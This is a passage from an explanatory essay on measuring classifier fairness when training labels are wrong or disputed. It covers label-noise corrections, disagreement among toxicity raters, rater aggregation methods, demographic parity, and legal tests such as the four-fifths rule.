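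The faulty labels widened the gap in every dataset, and the correction usually narrowed it again. The correction failed badly on the German credit data, perhaps because that dataset has only 1,000 cases. A second version did better there, with gaps of 0.0 and 1.6 points. This version needs only the sum of m and w for each group. It takes each person's loss and subtracts the loss from comparing one random person's prediction with another random person's label. All these tests changed the loss and the constraint together, so they do not show how much the doubtful constraint contributed.

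The correction can also do harm when there is little to correct. On the census data with its original labels, it increased the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy from 84% to 77%. The hospital example shows why. If the developer assumes that doctors miss 30% of sick people when they miss none, the corrected loss penalizes a missed patient almost twice as heavily as a false alarm, and the classifier will flag too many people. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra loss from wrong estimates is at most proportional to the error in the estimates. Small errors therefore do limited damage, but the proof does not help a developer find out how large they are.

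Other methods change the labels before training. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) links similar people in a network and corrects labels using these links, a model's confidence and an incentive for the groups to have equal shares of positive labels. That incentive is useful if the groups' true base rates are equal, but otherwise it pushes the method to change correct labels.

### Correcting for equal calibration

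Zhang and colleagues developed a correction for equal calibration. Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded share of positives at a given score gives the real share:

(recorded share − w) / (1 − m − w)

Their theorem, which covers any number of categories, splits the real calibration gap into one part due to different recorded shares and another due to different error rates. If the recorded shares are equal at every score, only the part due to error rates remains. Ordinary training tends to make the recorded shares equal, so a developer can get a real gap without imposing any constraint.

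The method adds a penalty to the loss. At each training step, two small models estimate the chance that a person is truly positive, one from the main model's score alone and the other from the score and the person's group. Both use known or estimated error rates to allow for wrong labels. If the second model predicts better than the first, people with the same score have different chances of being truly positive depending on their group, and the penalty rises. The program then adjusts the main model to reduce the ordinary loss and the penalty together. Zhang and colleagues prove that the conditional mutual information, on which the penalty is based, sets an upper limit on the calibration gap.

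They tested the penalty with seven existing loss functions on eight datasets. In four of the datasets, they added the errors themselves, to one group's labels only. When the error rates were known, the penalty reduced the gap in most cases, by up to 7.2 percentage points. The largest reduction, from 10.0 to 2.8 points, came from census data in which they had reversed 75% of the women's labels. A developer who knew that most of a group's labels were backwards could reverse them, so this result is little evidence of how the penalty would perform on ordinary records. With errors in only one direction, the gap for a standard loss fell from 2.9 to 1.6 points, close to the 1.3 points achieved with correct labels.

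A model with a small gap can also perform poorly. On law school data with label errors in one direction, the model with the smallest gap had an AUC of 0.257, which means it ranked people worse than guessing would.

The other four datasets contained real label errors. In three of them, which covered online comments, clothing and general images, the gap was below 1 point before any correction, leaving almost nothing to reduce. In the fourth, the labels were people's biased predictions of whether 856 school students would pass an exam. The penalty reduced the gap with all six loss functions tested, in one case from 7.3 to 4.8 points, but the results varied a lot between runs. The evidence that the method works on real label bias therefore comes from one small dataset.

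The penalty reduced the gap less when error rates were estimated than when they were known. When the researchers reversed 60% of the women's labels in the census data, the gap was 9.3 points with the standard loss, 2.2 points with the penalty and known error rates, and 6.1 points with the penalty and estimated rates.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much wrong estimates of m and w can distort the calculated gap. The limit grows quickly as the labels become less informative, because the calculation divides by 1 − m − w. Suppose half of the people with a certain score are sick. If doctors miss 30% of sick people, 35% of the group will be recorded as sick, and a developer who estimates the miss rate at 20% will calculate a real share of 44%. If doctors miss 70%, 15% will be recorded as sick, and a developer who estimates 60% will calculate 38%. The estimated miss rate is 10 points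 too low in both cases, but the error in the calculated share doubles from about 6 points to about 12.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates cannot in general be worked out from the recorded labels without further information or assumptions. Relabelling a trusted sample from each group can supply that information if each sample includes enough true positives and true negatives to estimate both rates.

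## When people disagree about the right label

Correcting a wrong label requires a way to find the right answer, such as a definitive medical test. No such test exists for whether an online comment is toxic. People who know the same facts about a comment can still disagree, and no agreed procedure can show that one side is mistaken. An auditor cannot estimate how often these contested labels are wrong, because the answer depends on whose labels count as right.

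### Who calls a post toxic

Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and developers train the classifiers on posts that people have labelled. These people, known as raters or annotators, are often crowd workers.

Early evidence that raters' backgrounds matter came from research on African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) warned that ignorance of dialect had led to racially biased detectors, according to *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025). A post that sounds friendly to speakers of the dialect can sound abusive to other people, and a classifier trained on those people's labels will learn to flag it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a later study by Sap's group that linked raters' political and racial attitudes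 to their toxicity judgements, including those of African American English.

Suvarna and colleagues compared toxicity ratings from members of eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, with ratings from outsiders. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about these groups and used a language model to make 4,302 more versions with comments before and after the post. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders then rated how toxic each version would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. For posts about Asian people, however, Asian raters called posts toxic more often than outsiders did.

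Suvarna and colleagues call these two kinds of disagreement "amplified harm" and "missed harm". Both names imply that the group's own labels are correct. The researchers recommend those labels as the gold standard, partly because a model trained on them was 75.2% accurate, versus 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. But they measured accuracy against the group's own labels, which gave the first model an advantage. A model trained on the majority vote of both sides reached 74.9%, which is about two fewer correct posts than the first model in a test set of 669.

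The recommendation also assumes that a group has a shared view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed, meaning they use them among themselves to express pride or friendship. The study had 21 raters and 300 posts, and every rater belonged to a group that had reclaimed the slur. Agreement was poor, as the three sets of raters scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters came from networks for people who work in AI, so these figures do not describe whole communities, but they show that people in the same group can read the same post very differently.

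Some of this disagreement came from missing information. The same slur can be friendly from one author and hateful from another, and the raters saw only the text. Chance and colleagues asked them to judge each post twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming the opposite. Their answers often changed. But even when all the raters assumed that the author belonged to the group, alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20, so knowing who wrote the posts would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

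Chance and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores comments for toxicity. For posts containing the n-word, the tool's score differed from the share of raters who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.14 when raters assumed the author was not Black, and by 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. The tool therefore scores these posts roughly as Black raters would if they assumed the author was not Black, which disadvantages Black users who have reclaimed the word.

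### A false positive gap that changes sign

Suppose a platform audits its classifier on 100 posts written in a dialect and 100 other posts. Outside raters call 30 of the dialect posts toxic. Raters from the community that speaks the dialect call only 10 of those 30 toxic and agree that the other 70 are harmless. The classifier flags 25 of the 30, including all 10 that the community raters call toxic. On the 100 non-dialect posts, everyone agrees that 20 are toxic, and the classifier flags 16 of those and 4 harmless posts.

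| | Dialect posts, outsiders' labels | Dialect posts, community's labels | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Toxic and flagged | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Not toxic | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Not toxic but flagged | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 83.3% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 16.7% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Share flagged | 25% | 25% | 20% |

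Under the outsiders' labels, the classifier never flags a harmless dialect post, so its false positive rate is 5 percentage points lower for dialect posts than for other posts. Under the community's labels, the rate is almost 12 points higher for dialect posts. The gap in positive predictive value also changes sign. Only the share flagged stays the same, and it doesn't measure whether the platform should have flagged the 15 disputed posts.

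To equalize false positive rates under the outsiders' labels, a developer would lower the threshold for dialect posts until the classifier flagged three or four more of the posts that everyone considers harmless. Under the community's labels, the developer would instead raise the threshold until about ten of the disputed flags disappeared.

Methods for correcting label errors cannot settle which side is right. If the community is right, the outsiders mislabel 22% of harmless dialect posts as toxic (20 of 90). If the outsiders are right, the community misses 67% of toxic posts (20 of 30). An auditor who used either pair of error rates to correct the other side's labels would get back the labels they had assumed to be true.

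Leaving out the disputed posts would also favour one side. On the 80 dialect posts that everyone agrees about, the classifier makes no errors, flagging all 10 toxic posts and none of the 70 harmless ones. The audit would ignore 15 of the classifier's 25 flags on dialect posts, which are the ones the community objects to.

### How majority voting picks a side

Most datasets store one label per post, usually the one that most raters chose. Suppose five raters, drawn at random from a large pool, label each dialect post, and raters from the same group always agree. On the 20 disputed posts, the label then depends on whether at least three of the five come from the community.

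| Share of the pool from the community | Disputed posts labelled not toxic, on average | False positive rate on dialect posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 36% | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 10 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 18.8 | 15.9% |
| 100% | 20 | 16.7% |

The false positive rate on the other posts is 5%, so the audit would find a bias in favour of dialect posts if less than about 36% of the rater pool came from the community, and a bias against them if more did. Whoever recruits the raters therefore determines which bias the audit finds, probably without knowing it.

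Adding raters to each post makes a minority less likely to outvote the others. If 20% of the pool comes from the community, its members form a majority on 5.8% of the disputed posts with five raters per post, but on only 0.4% with fifteen. A larger panel shows more reliably what most of the pool thinks, which is useful when the minority's answers are mistakes.

Majority voting can still be defended as democratic. A platform needs one rule for everybody, and a vote among raters who represent its users is a reasonable way to choose one. The objection is that the same people are outvoted every time, including on posts they wrote for each other. Xu and Jurgens say that if disagreement follows social lines, combining everyone's labels into one is a normative choice as well as a technical one.

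### Separating disagreement from mistakes

Raters also make mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Unclear instructions, tiredness and rushing all cause disagreement that doesn't reflect a difference of opinion.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for telling these causes apart. It starts with the label that a rater means to give:

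rater's intended label = shared reading of the item + rater's own interpretation

The recorded label can differ from the intended one for three other reasons, which the framework measures separately:

- The item may be ambiguous. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and the same rater may read it differently on different days.
- A rater may have a lasting tendency. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive may regularly fail to notice it.
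- A rater may make a momentary mistake, for example because of distraction.

If two raters understand "You're being ridiculous" in the same way but disagree on whether it is offensive, the disagreement comes from their own interpretations. Only this part of the framework corresponds to a contested label. More context could resolve much of the ambiguity, and training or a second look could correct many of the mistakes.

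One label per rater is not enough to separate these causes. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four raters decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same raters reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The researchers first counted an answer as an error if it differed from the consensus. The odds of an error were then nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this follows partly from the method, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of answers. Next they counted an answer as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. Errors were then less common on ambiguous items, because raters tended to stand by their answers to them, as we would expect if they really disagreed.

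The framework also tests whether a task has one shared truth. If it does, whether reviewers accept an answer should depend mainly on the item, because some items confuse everybody. If raters have different truths, acceptance should depend more on the raters, and some pairs should consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning. In this dataset, the variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between reviewers, 0.23 between pairs of raters and 0.02 between the people who gave the answers.

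Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their results are mixed. The largest variance is between reviewers, and it may only mean that some were stricter than others. The variance between pairs, the clearest sign of different interpretations, is only a quarter of the variance between items. Four raters are also very few for estimating differences between people. The researchers acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. They have not tried the method on toxicity, where it would need many more raters, each labelling some posts twice.

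### Inferring one truth from many raters

If raters disagree mostly because they make mistakes, a statistical method can estimate the true labels better than majority voting. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. It assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, such as missing 10% of toxic posts. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, for instance the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing.

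This works well for sorting careful raters from careless ones. But suppose four outsiders and one member of the community label all 100 dialect posts. The majority calls 30 posts toxic, and the community member agrees about only 10 of them. The method estimates that this rater misses 67% of toxic posts, while the outsiders appear to make no errors. In the next round, the community member's vote counts for very little. The labels don't change, and the estimates make the platform's only rater from the community look unreliable.

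*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each group of raters its own true label for an item, instead of one true label for everyone. The model assumes that raters give their own group's true label when they are paying attention and otherwise answer independently of the item. It estimates each group's label for every item and how often each rater pays attention.

The simulated data used to test NUTMEG had 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed about more items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the correct values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes each item has one correct label.

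Small groups' labels remain hard to recover. If 20% of raters belong to the minority and five raters see each item, about a third of the items will have no minority rater. In the simulations, when the minority made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG needed five ratings per item to recover the minority's label 92% of the time. When the minority made up 10%, even fifteen ratings per item were not enough to reach that rate.

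The strongest objection to NUTMEG is that it treats disagreement within a group the way older methods treat disagreement between groups. If one Black rater reads a post differently from most other Black raters, the model can only treat the difference as inattention. The simulations could not expose this weakness because each simulated group had a single truth. Raters in the reclaimed-slur study disagreed widely with others in their own group, and Ivey and colleagues found something similar in real ratings of offensiveness. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, but the difference for offensiveness was not significant. When the researchers read the offensive comments, they found that many were a matter of individual taste, such as encouraging remarks that contained swear words.

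NUTMEG also gives the auditor two labels for each disputed post. Two labels reflect the disagreement more faithfully than one, but calculating a false positive rate requires a single label for every post, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two groups' labels.

### Keeping the distribution of labels

A dataset can store how the raters split instead of a single label. If three raters call a comment moderately severe and two call it very severe, the label becomes 60% moderately severe and 40% very severe, and developers train the classifier to predict those shares.

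In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Instagram comments that five raters had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. The main analysis covered 9,553 comments, after excluding 1,757 on which two or more grades tied for the most votes. All five raters agreed on only 392 of the comments analyzed (4.1%). On another 1,948 (20.4%), the most common grade received only two of the five votes, yet an ordinary dataset would record it as the correct answer.

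They compared two versions of the same model, one trained on the most common grade and one on the distribution of grades. Both predicted the most common grade about equally well, scoring 0.685 and 0.696 on a standard measure of accuracy. The gap was much larger on the Brier score, where the first version scored 0.294 and the second 0.155. The Brier score here measures the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. An audit that measures only accuracy would miss this difference.

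Most of the improvement did not require retraining. Bisharat and colleagues adjusted the first model's output with a small formula fitted to the raters' shares, and its score fell to 0.144. The same adjustment brought the second model's score to 0.137. Even a perfect model could not score below about 0.069, because five raters are a small sample of the people who might have rated a comment.

The Instagram data did not identify the raters, so the researchers used a separate dataset about irony to compare men and women. Men and women called similar shares of its texts ironic (32% and 30%), but the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers on 26% of the texts. The model trained on distributions matched both groups' judgements better than an adjusted model trained on majority labels, improving the Brier score by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. But it still matched women's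 judgements less well than men's, and the gap did not narrow (0.037 with majority labels and 0.038 with distributions).

A single predicted distribution cannot match two groups that disagree. If 70% of men and 30% of women call a text ironic, a prediction of 50% is 20 points away from both. The irony results also come from only one dataset and one way of dividing the raters, and mistakes in this task do little harm.

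An auditor can calculate error rates from a distribution by counting each post as partly toxic. If 20% of the raters come from the dialect community, each disputed post counts as 0.8 of a toxic post and 0.2 of a harmless one. The false positive rate is then 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, compared with 1.2% under majority voting. If half of the raters come from the community, the rate is 9.4%. The result is less extreme when the community is a small minority, but it still depends on who the raters are, and the gap still changes sign.

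The distribution of raters' answers also counts careless answers as genuine opinions, so it works best after an effort to remove mistakes. A platform must still decide whether to keep or remove each post, and if it removes every post that at least half of the raters would call toxic, it is using majority voting again.

Bisharat and colleagues recommend showing the distribution to human moderators, who might handle a divided case differently from a clear one. They did not test whether this improves decisions. A platform also could not rely on a model's own uncertainty to find the divided cases, because in their data uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying the comments on which raters disagreed.

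### Reporting the gap under each group's labels

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between the two sets of labels can report the error rates under both, as in the table of dialect posts. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the choice, and sometimes none do. Suppose the classifier also flagged 10 of the 70 dialect posts that everyone considers harmless. Its false positive rate on dialect posts would be 14% by the outsiders' labels and 28% by the community's. Both are well above the 5% for other posts, so the auditor could report a higher rate for dialect posts without settling the dispute.

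This approach needs enough ratings from every group. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a toxicity model that predicts how members of a particular group would label a post about a particular target group. Using a separate component for every combination of rater group and target group would leave some components with very little data to learn from, because some combinations make up only about 1% of a dataset. The model therefore has one component for each rater group and one for each target group, and adds their outputs. With eight groups of each kind, it needs 16 components instead of 64.

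A platform can then set weights for whose view counts most on each kind of post. Gupta and colleagues argue that the people a post targets may deserve more weight, because they understand the harm better or have more at stake. Setting weights makes the platform's choice visible, which is better than letting it depend on who was recruited to label the posts, but somebody still has to justify the weights. The argument for giving targets more weight applies more easily to insults than to the dialect example, where the community wrote the posts and its claim to authority is that it knows what the words mean.

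Predicting a group's labels also risks stereotyping. Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's group does not reliably predict their judgements, and that predictions from sparse data may reflect stereotypes of the group. The same problem affects any report with a column headed "the community's labels". If the community is divided, that column shows the majority's view and omits the dissenters' views, just as the pooled vote omitted the community's.

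An auditor can reduce this problem by calculating the false positive rate separately under each rater's labels. The report might then state that the rate is higher for dialect posts than for other posts under the labels of seven of the ten community raters, and lower under the labels of the other three. This requires every rater to label all the posts, which is expensive.

The more serious objection is that a report with two opposite results does not show the platform what to do. According to Xu and Jurgens, most fairness evaluations in this field have the same limitation, because they describe differences between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair.

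### Letting a policy or a chosen authority decide

A company can also end the dispute by writing a rule. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook separated questions about what a policy should be from questions about whether people and classifiers apply it correctly. For example, whether a ban on bullying should depend on the victim's group is a policy question, but data can show whether labellers follow the written ban equally well for every group.

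To check the labellers, the company has an expert in the policy judge a subset of the posts and treats the expert's answers as correct, so any difference between a labeller and the expert counts as an error. Bakalar and colleagues estimate how likely a violation has to be before a labeller removes a post. They do not simply compare error rates between groups, partly because obvious cases such as "Happy birthday!" can dominate those rates.

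Their method comes from signal detection theory, a model of human judgement that psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. It assumes that each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and that the labeller removes the post if the impression is strong enough. The impressions from harmless posts and from violations follow two bell curves of equal width. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it, then

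cut-off t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

distance between the curves d = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

If p is the share of posts that break the policy, the probability of a violation at the cut-off is

1 / (1 + c), where c = (1 − p)/p × exp(d²/2 − t × d)

Suppose labellers remove 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of violations in each of two groups, but 20% of group A's posts are violations and only 10% of group B's. The formula gives a probability of 29% for group A and 15% for group B. Although the error rates are equal, labellers remove group B's posts on weaker evidence. Bakalar and colleagues would consider this unfair unless the company had decided that mistakes about the two groups have different costs. Their position is close to Long's defence of a single threshold.

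This method is suited to mistakes in applying a policy. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that it gives wrong estimates when the data mix obvious violations, obviously harmless posts and truly ambiguous ones, because two bell curves cannot represent three kinds of post. It is therefore least reliable for the disputed posts.

A written policy has advantages. Users can read it and argue against it, which they cannot do with the unstated opinions of a rater pool, and the company has to take responsibility for the choice. The strongest objection is that a biased policy passes the audit. If the policy bans certain words whoever uses them, the expert will label the dialect posts as the outsiders did, and the measured false positive rate will be 0%. Bakalar and colleagues accept this objection. They advise the company to re-examine the policy or the product if people still think a system is unfair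 after it has passed, but they do not specify what the policy should contain.

Written rules also need interpretation. The raters of the Instagram comments had a rubric with examples for each grade of severity, but agreed completely on only 4.1% of the comments. These raters were crowd workers. Trained experts would probably agree more often, though perhaps only because they share the same assumptions.

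A platform could try to base its policy on questions where people agree more. In the reclaimed-slur study, raters agreed most about whether a slur was derogatory when they made no assumption about who had written the post. Even on that question, alpha was only between 0.19 and 0.33, so a rule against derogatory uses would leave many posts in dispute.

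## Measures that do without labels, and what they assume instead

When nobody can settle which labels are right, an auditor can use a measure that ignores them. The obvious choice is demographic parity, which compares only the share of each group that a classifier flags. But making equal shares the goal requires a belief about how the groups actually compare, and labels are the usual evidence for such beliefs.

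### Demographic parity as a fallback

In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), researchers at the insurer AXA, present the Fairness Compass, a decision tree that leads developers through a series of questions to a fairness measure. One question is whether reliable labels exist. A biopsy can establish whether a tumour is malignant, and people can label pictures of animals accurately. Reoffending is harder to label because the crime lies in the future and the police may never detect it. If the labels are human judgements, developers should first try to correct any bias in them. If they still can't trust the labels, Ruf and Detyniecki advise them to avoid measures such as equalized odds and choose demographic parity or a variant of it. One variant compares people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as past convictions for fraud, though a record of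 convictions can have the same faults as a label.

The order of the questions creates a problem. The first question in the tree is whether the groups' base rates should count as equal, and a yes leads straight to demographic parity. Developers who think the base rates really differ go on to the question about labels, but if they have no reliable labels, they are led to demographic parity anyway. Ruf and Detyniecki mention that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women. A developer who knew this but distrusted the hospital's diagnoses would end up with a tool that flags men and women equally often.

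Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, use demographic parity to produce labels. They chose this measure because it needs no true labels. Their algorithm, FairCrowd, combines several raters' answers into one label per item and keeps the share of positive labels nearly equal in two groups. It starts from an estimated probability that each item is positive. The usual cut-off for a positive label is 50%, and FairCrowd raises it in one group and lowers it in the other until the gap between the two shares is within a chosen limit. It may label borderline items at random.

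One good reason to distrust a plain majority vote is that it can amplify a bias the raters share. Suppose each rater has a 55% chance of calling a post by group A toxic and a 45% chance for a post by group B. If 15 raters vote independently, the majority will call about 65% of A's posts toxic and 35% of B's, so a 10-point bias in each rater becomes a 31-point gap in the labels.

However, Singer and colleagues also prove that with enough competent raters, the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true ones. If the true labels differ between groups, FairCrowd has to replace some correct labels with wrong ones. Singer and colleagues argue that the truth may be unfair. That is a better reason to change a decision about a person than to change the description of a post. In the dialect example, one way to equalize the shares would be to label 20 dialect posts toxic, matching the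 20 in the other set. Both sides would reject this, because outsiders call 30 of the dialect posts toxic and the community calls 10 of them toxic.

### What equal selection rates leave out

Demographic parity depends only on the share of each group that a classifier selects, not on which members it selects. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) describe a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If each group has 1,000 job applicants and half of them are qualified, this classifier selects the 500 qualified applicants in group A and the 500 unqualified applicants in group B. Demographic parity holds exactly, as it would if the employer drew 500 names from each group by lottery.

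Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier when the true base rates differ. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the average of the two groups' accuracies can then be at most one minus half the difference in base rates. With 500 positives among 1,000 people in group A and 200 among 1,000 in group B, the limit is 85%. A classifier that flags exactly the right 500 people in A must also flag 500 in B, at least 300 of them negatives, so its accuracy in B is at most 70%. An auditor without reliable labels can't tell how large the loss of accuracy is, because it depends on the true base rates.

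A gap in selection rates does not prove bias either. Singer and colleagues show that a rater who judges every group's items in the same way can still produce a gap if the groups' items differ. Buyl and De Bie give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Most departments showed no such pattern. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether to compare acceptance rates across the whole university or within each department is a matter of judgement. The comparison by department clears the admissions staff of bias, but it takes for granted how many places the university gives each subject.

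Developers who use demographic parity in training still need labels, because the model learns from them whom to flag within each group. In the hospital example, doctors miss all 150 sick people in group B who have unusual symptoms. A model trained on the hospital's records learns to flag the 500 sick people in group A and the 350 diagnosed ones in group B. To flag 500 in group B, it must add 150 of the 650 people it scores as healthy. On average, only about 35 of them will be sick. The model then flags equal shares of both groups, but it misses 115 sick people in group B and none in group A. If doctors had missed patients at random instead, sick people would still tend to score higher than healthy ones, and lowering the threshold would mostly add sick people.

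### Two assumptions about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace disagreements about fairness measures to disagreements about what the data represent. They distinguish the quality that ought to decide a case, which nobody can observe directly, from the recorded version of it. Anyone who claims that a decision based on the records is fair must assume something about how the two are related.

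One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely match the underlying quality. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in that quality, so any difference in the records comes from data collection or unequal treatment. For example, a group's higher arrest rate would reflect more crime under the first assumption and more policing under the second.

The second assumption has a moral version. Ruf and Detyniecki give the example of universities that admit more students from disadvantaged backgrounds because they blame weaker preparation on social injustice rather than on the student. Such a university accepts that exam results differ between groups but decides that the difference should not count. Better data could not refute this decision, because it is about what people deserve. The moral version has no use in medical diagnosis, because a hospital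 can't choose to disregard men's lower rate of breast cancer.

Yeom and Tschantz work out which measure suits which assumption. They base this on disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in the share flagged is larger than the gap in their true base rates. They consider an assumption to justify a measure if, under that assumption, every classifier that satisfies the measure avoids amplification and every perfect classifier satisfies the measure.

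Demographic parity always avoids amplification, because it requires the same share of each group to be flagged. A perfect classifier passes it only if the true base rates are equal, so the measure fits the assumption "we're all equal". Equalized odds fits the assumption "what you see is what you get". When equalized odds holds, the gap in the share flagged cannot exceed the gap in recorded base rates. This limit gives little protection if the records are wrong, as with the hiring classifier that copied a manager's biased marks. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) also connects equal calibration to "what you see is what you get", because equal calibration accepts differences in outcome to the extent that recorded base rates differ.

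Some measures tolerate certain label errors, so they need a weaker assumption than perfect records.

| Measure | Sufficient assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The groups' true base rates are equal, or the difference should not count | A classifier that is always right fails |
| Equal opportunity | The people recorded as positive really are, and are typical of all positives | The classifier finds fewer of one group's positives and still passes |
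| Equalized odds | The recorded labels are right | The classifier passes with a gap that has no basis in fact |
| Equal calibration | The labels are right, or wrong equally often in each group and at random | The same score means greater need or risk in one group |
| Predictive parity | The same as for equal calibration | A flag is more reliable in one group than in the other |

Yeom and Tschantz reject predictive parity because it does not prevent amplification even when the labels are correct. Suppose again that group A has 500 positives and group B has 200. A classifier flags 800 people in A and 50 in B. In both groups, 58% of the flagged people and 18% of the others are positive. Predictive parity holds, but the shares flagged differ by 75 percentage points, while the base rates differ by 30. Long would probably not object to this classifier, because it applies the same standard to everyone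 and a flag is equally reliable in each group. Anyone who adopts disparity amplification as the criterion has therefore taken a side in the argument over COMPAS.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) notes that Friedler and colleagues do not discuss positions between the two assumptions. Yeom and Tschantz add a range of such positions by assuming that a fraction α of the recorded gap in base rates is real. The gap in the share flagged should then be no more than α times the recorded gap. In ProPublica's data, the recorded gap is 12 percentage points, so if half of it is real, the shares flagged may differ by up to 6 points. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, so it fails the test even if the whole recorded gap is real.

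Because α cannot be more than 1, this test allows for records that exaggerate a difference but not for records that understate one, as robbery arrests may do. Even so, understatement would justify the gap in COMPAS flags only if the real difference in reoffending were about twice the recorded one. An auditor also has to get α from outside the records, and one who guesses wrong will either excuse an unjustified gap or reject an accurate classifier.

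### Comparing two sets of decisions

Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, avoid assumptions about the truth by comparing two sets of decisions about the same people. Differential parity holds if the difference between the two sets is unrelated to group membership. In their example, one recruiter rates every woman a point higher than a second recruiter does, and every man two points lower. The averages might look like this:

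| | First recruiter | Second recruiter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Men | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The first recruiter favours women by three points compared with the second, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone who is biased. The first recruiter is right if the women are better qualified by two points, the second is right if the men are better qualified by one point, and both are wrong if the groups are equally qualified.

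An auditor could apply equalized odds here only by treating one recruiter's decisions as the labels, and the result could depend on which recruiter they chose. The result of differential parity doesn't depend on that choice. If one set of decisions are trustworthy labels, requiring equal average differences is the same as base rate tracking, which conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

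The comparison normally requires both recruiters to see the same applicants. When they don't, Yu and colleagues train a model on one recruiter's ratings and compare its errors on each recruiter's applicants. In tests on ratings of facial beauty, this method wrongly reported a relative bias, or missed a real one, less than 10% of the time.

Two recruiters with the same bias will satisfy differential parity. If both rate every woman two points too low, the difference between their ratings is the same for women and men. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a company could defend biased decisions by comparing them with an equally biased reference set.

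Their study of admissions to a computing PhD programme illustrates the risk. Five committee members rated 148 applicants in 2022 and 174 in 2023, then agreed on a joint rating for each. Privacy rules kept race and gender out of the data, so the researchers compared applicants with and without an American degree. In both years, one member rated applicants with American degrees lower than the committee did, and the researchers suggest warning that member. They treat the joint ratings as ground truth partly because the 2022 and 2023 ratings showed no bias relative to each other. But four of the five members were the same in both years, so this comparison would have missed a lasting preference for American degrees. In 2022, another member rated applicants with American degrees higher than all four colleagues did, yet did not differ significantly from the joint ratings. Yu and colleagues suggest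 that this member persuaded the others. If so, the joint ratings may reflect one person's bias, and the member who would be warned may have rated applicants more fairly.

### Which legal tests use labels

American employment law uses selection rates and labels at different stages. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that formally treats everyone alike but excludes one group much more than another. Regulators check for this with the four-fifths rule, a guideline that compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well. The classifier that copied the manager's marks selected 50% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 40%.

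New York City applies a similar calculation to automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, employers that use these tools need a yearly independent audit of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio. A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well on these figures.

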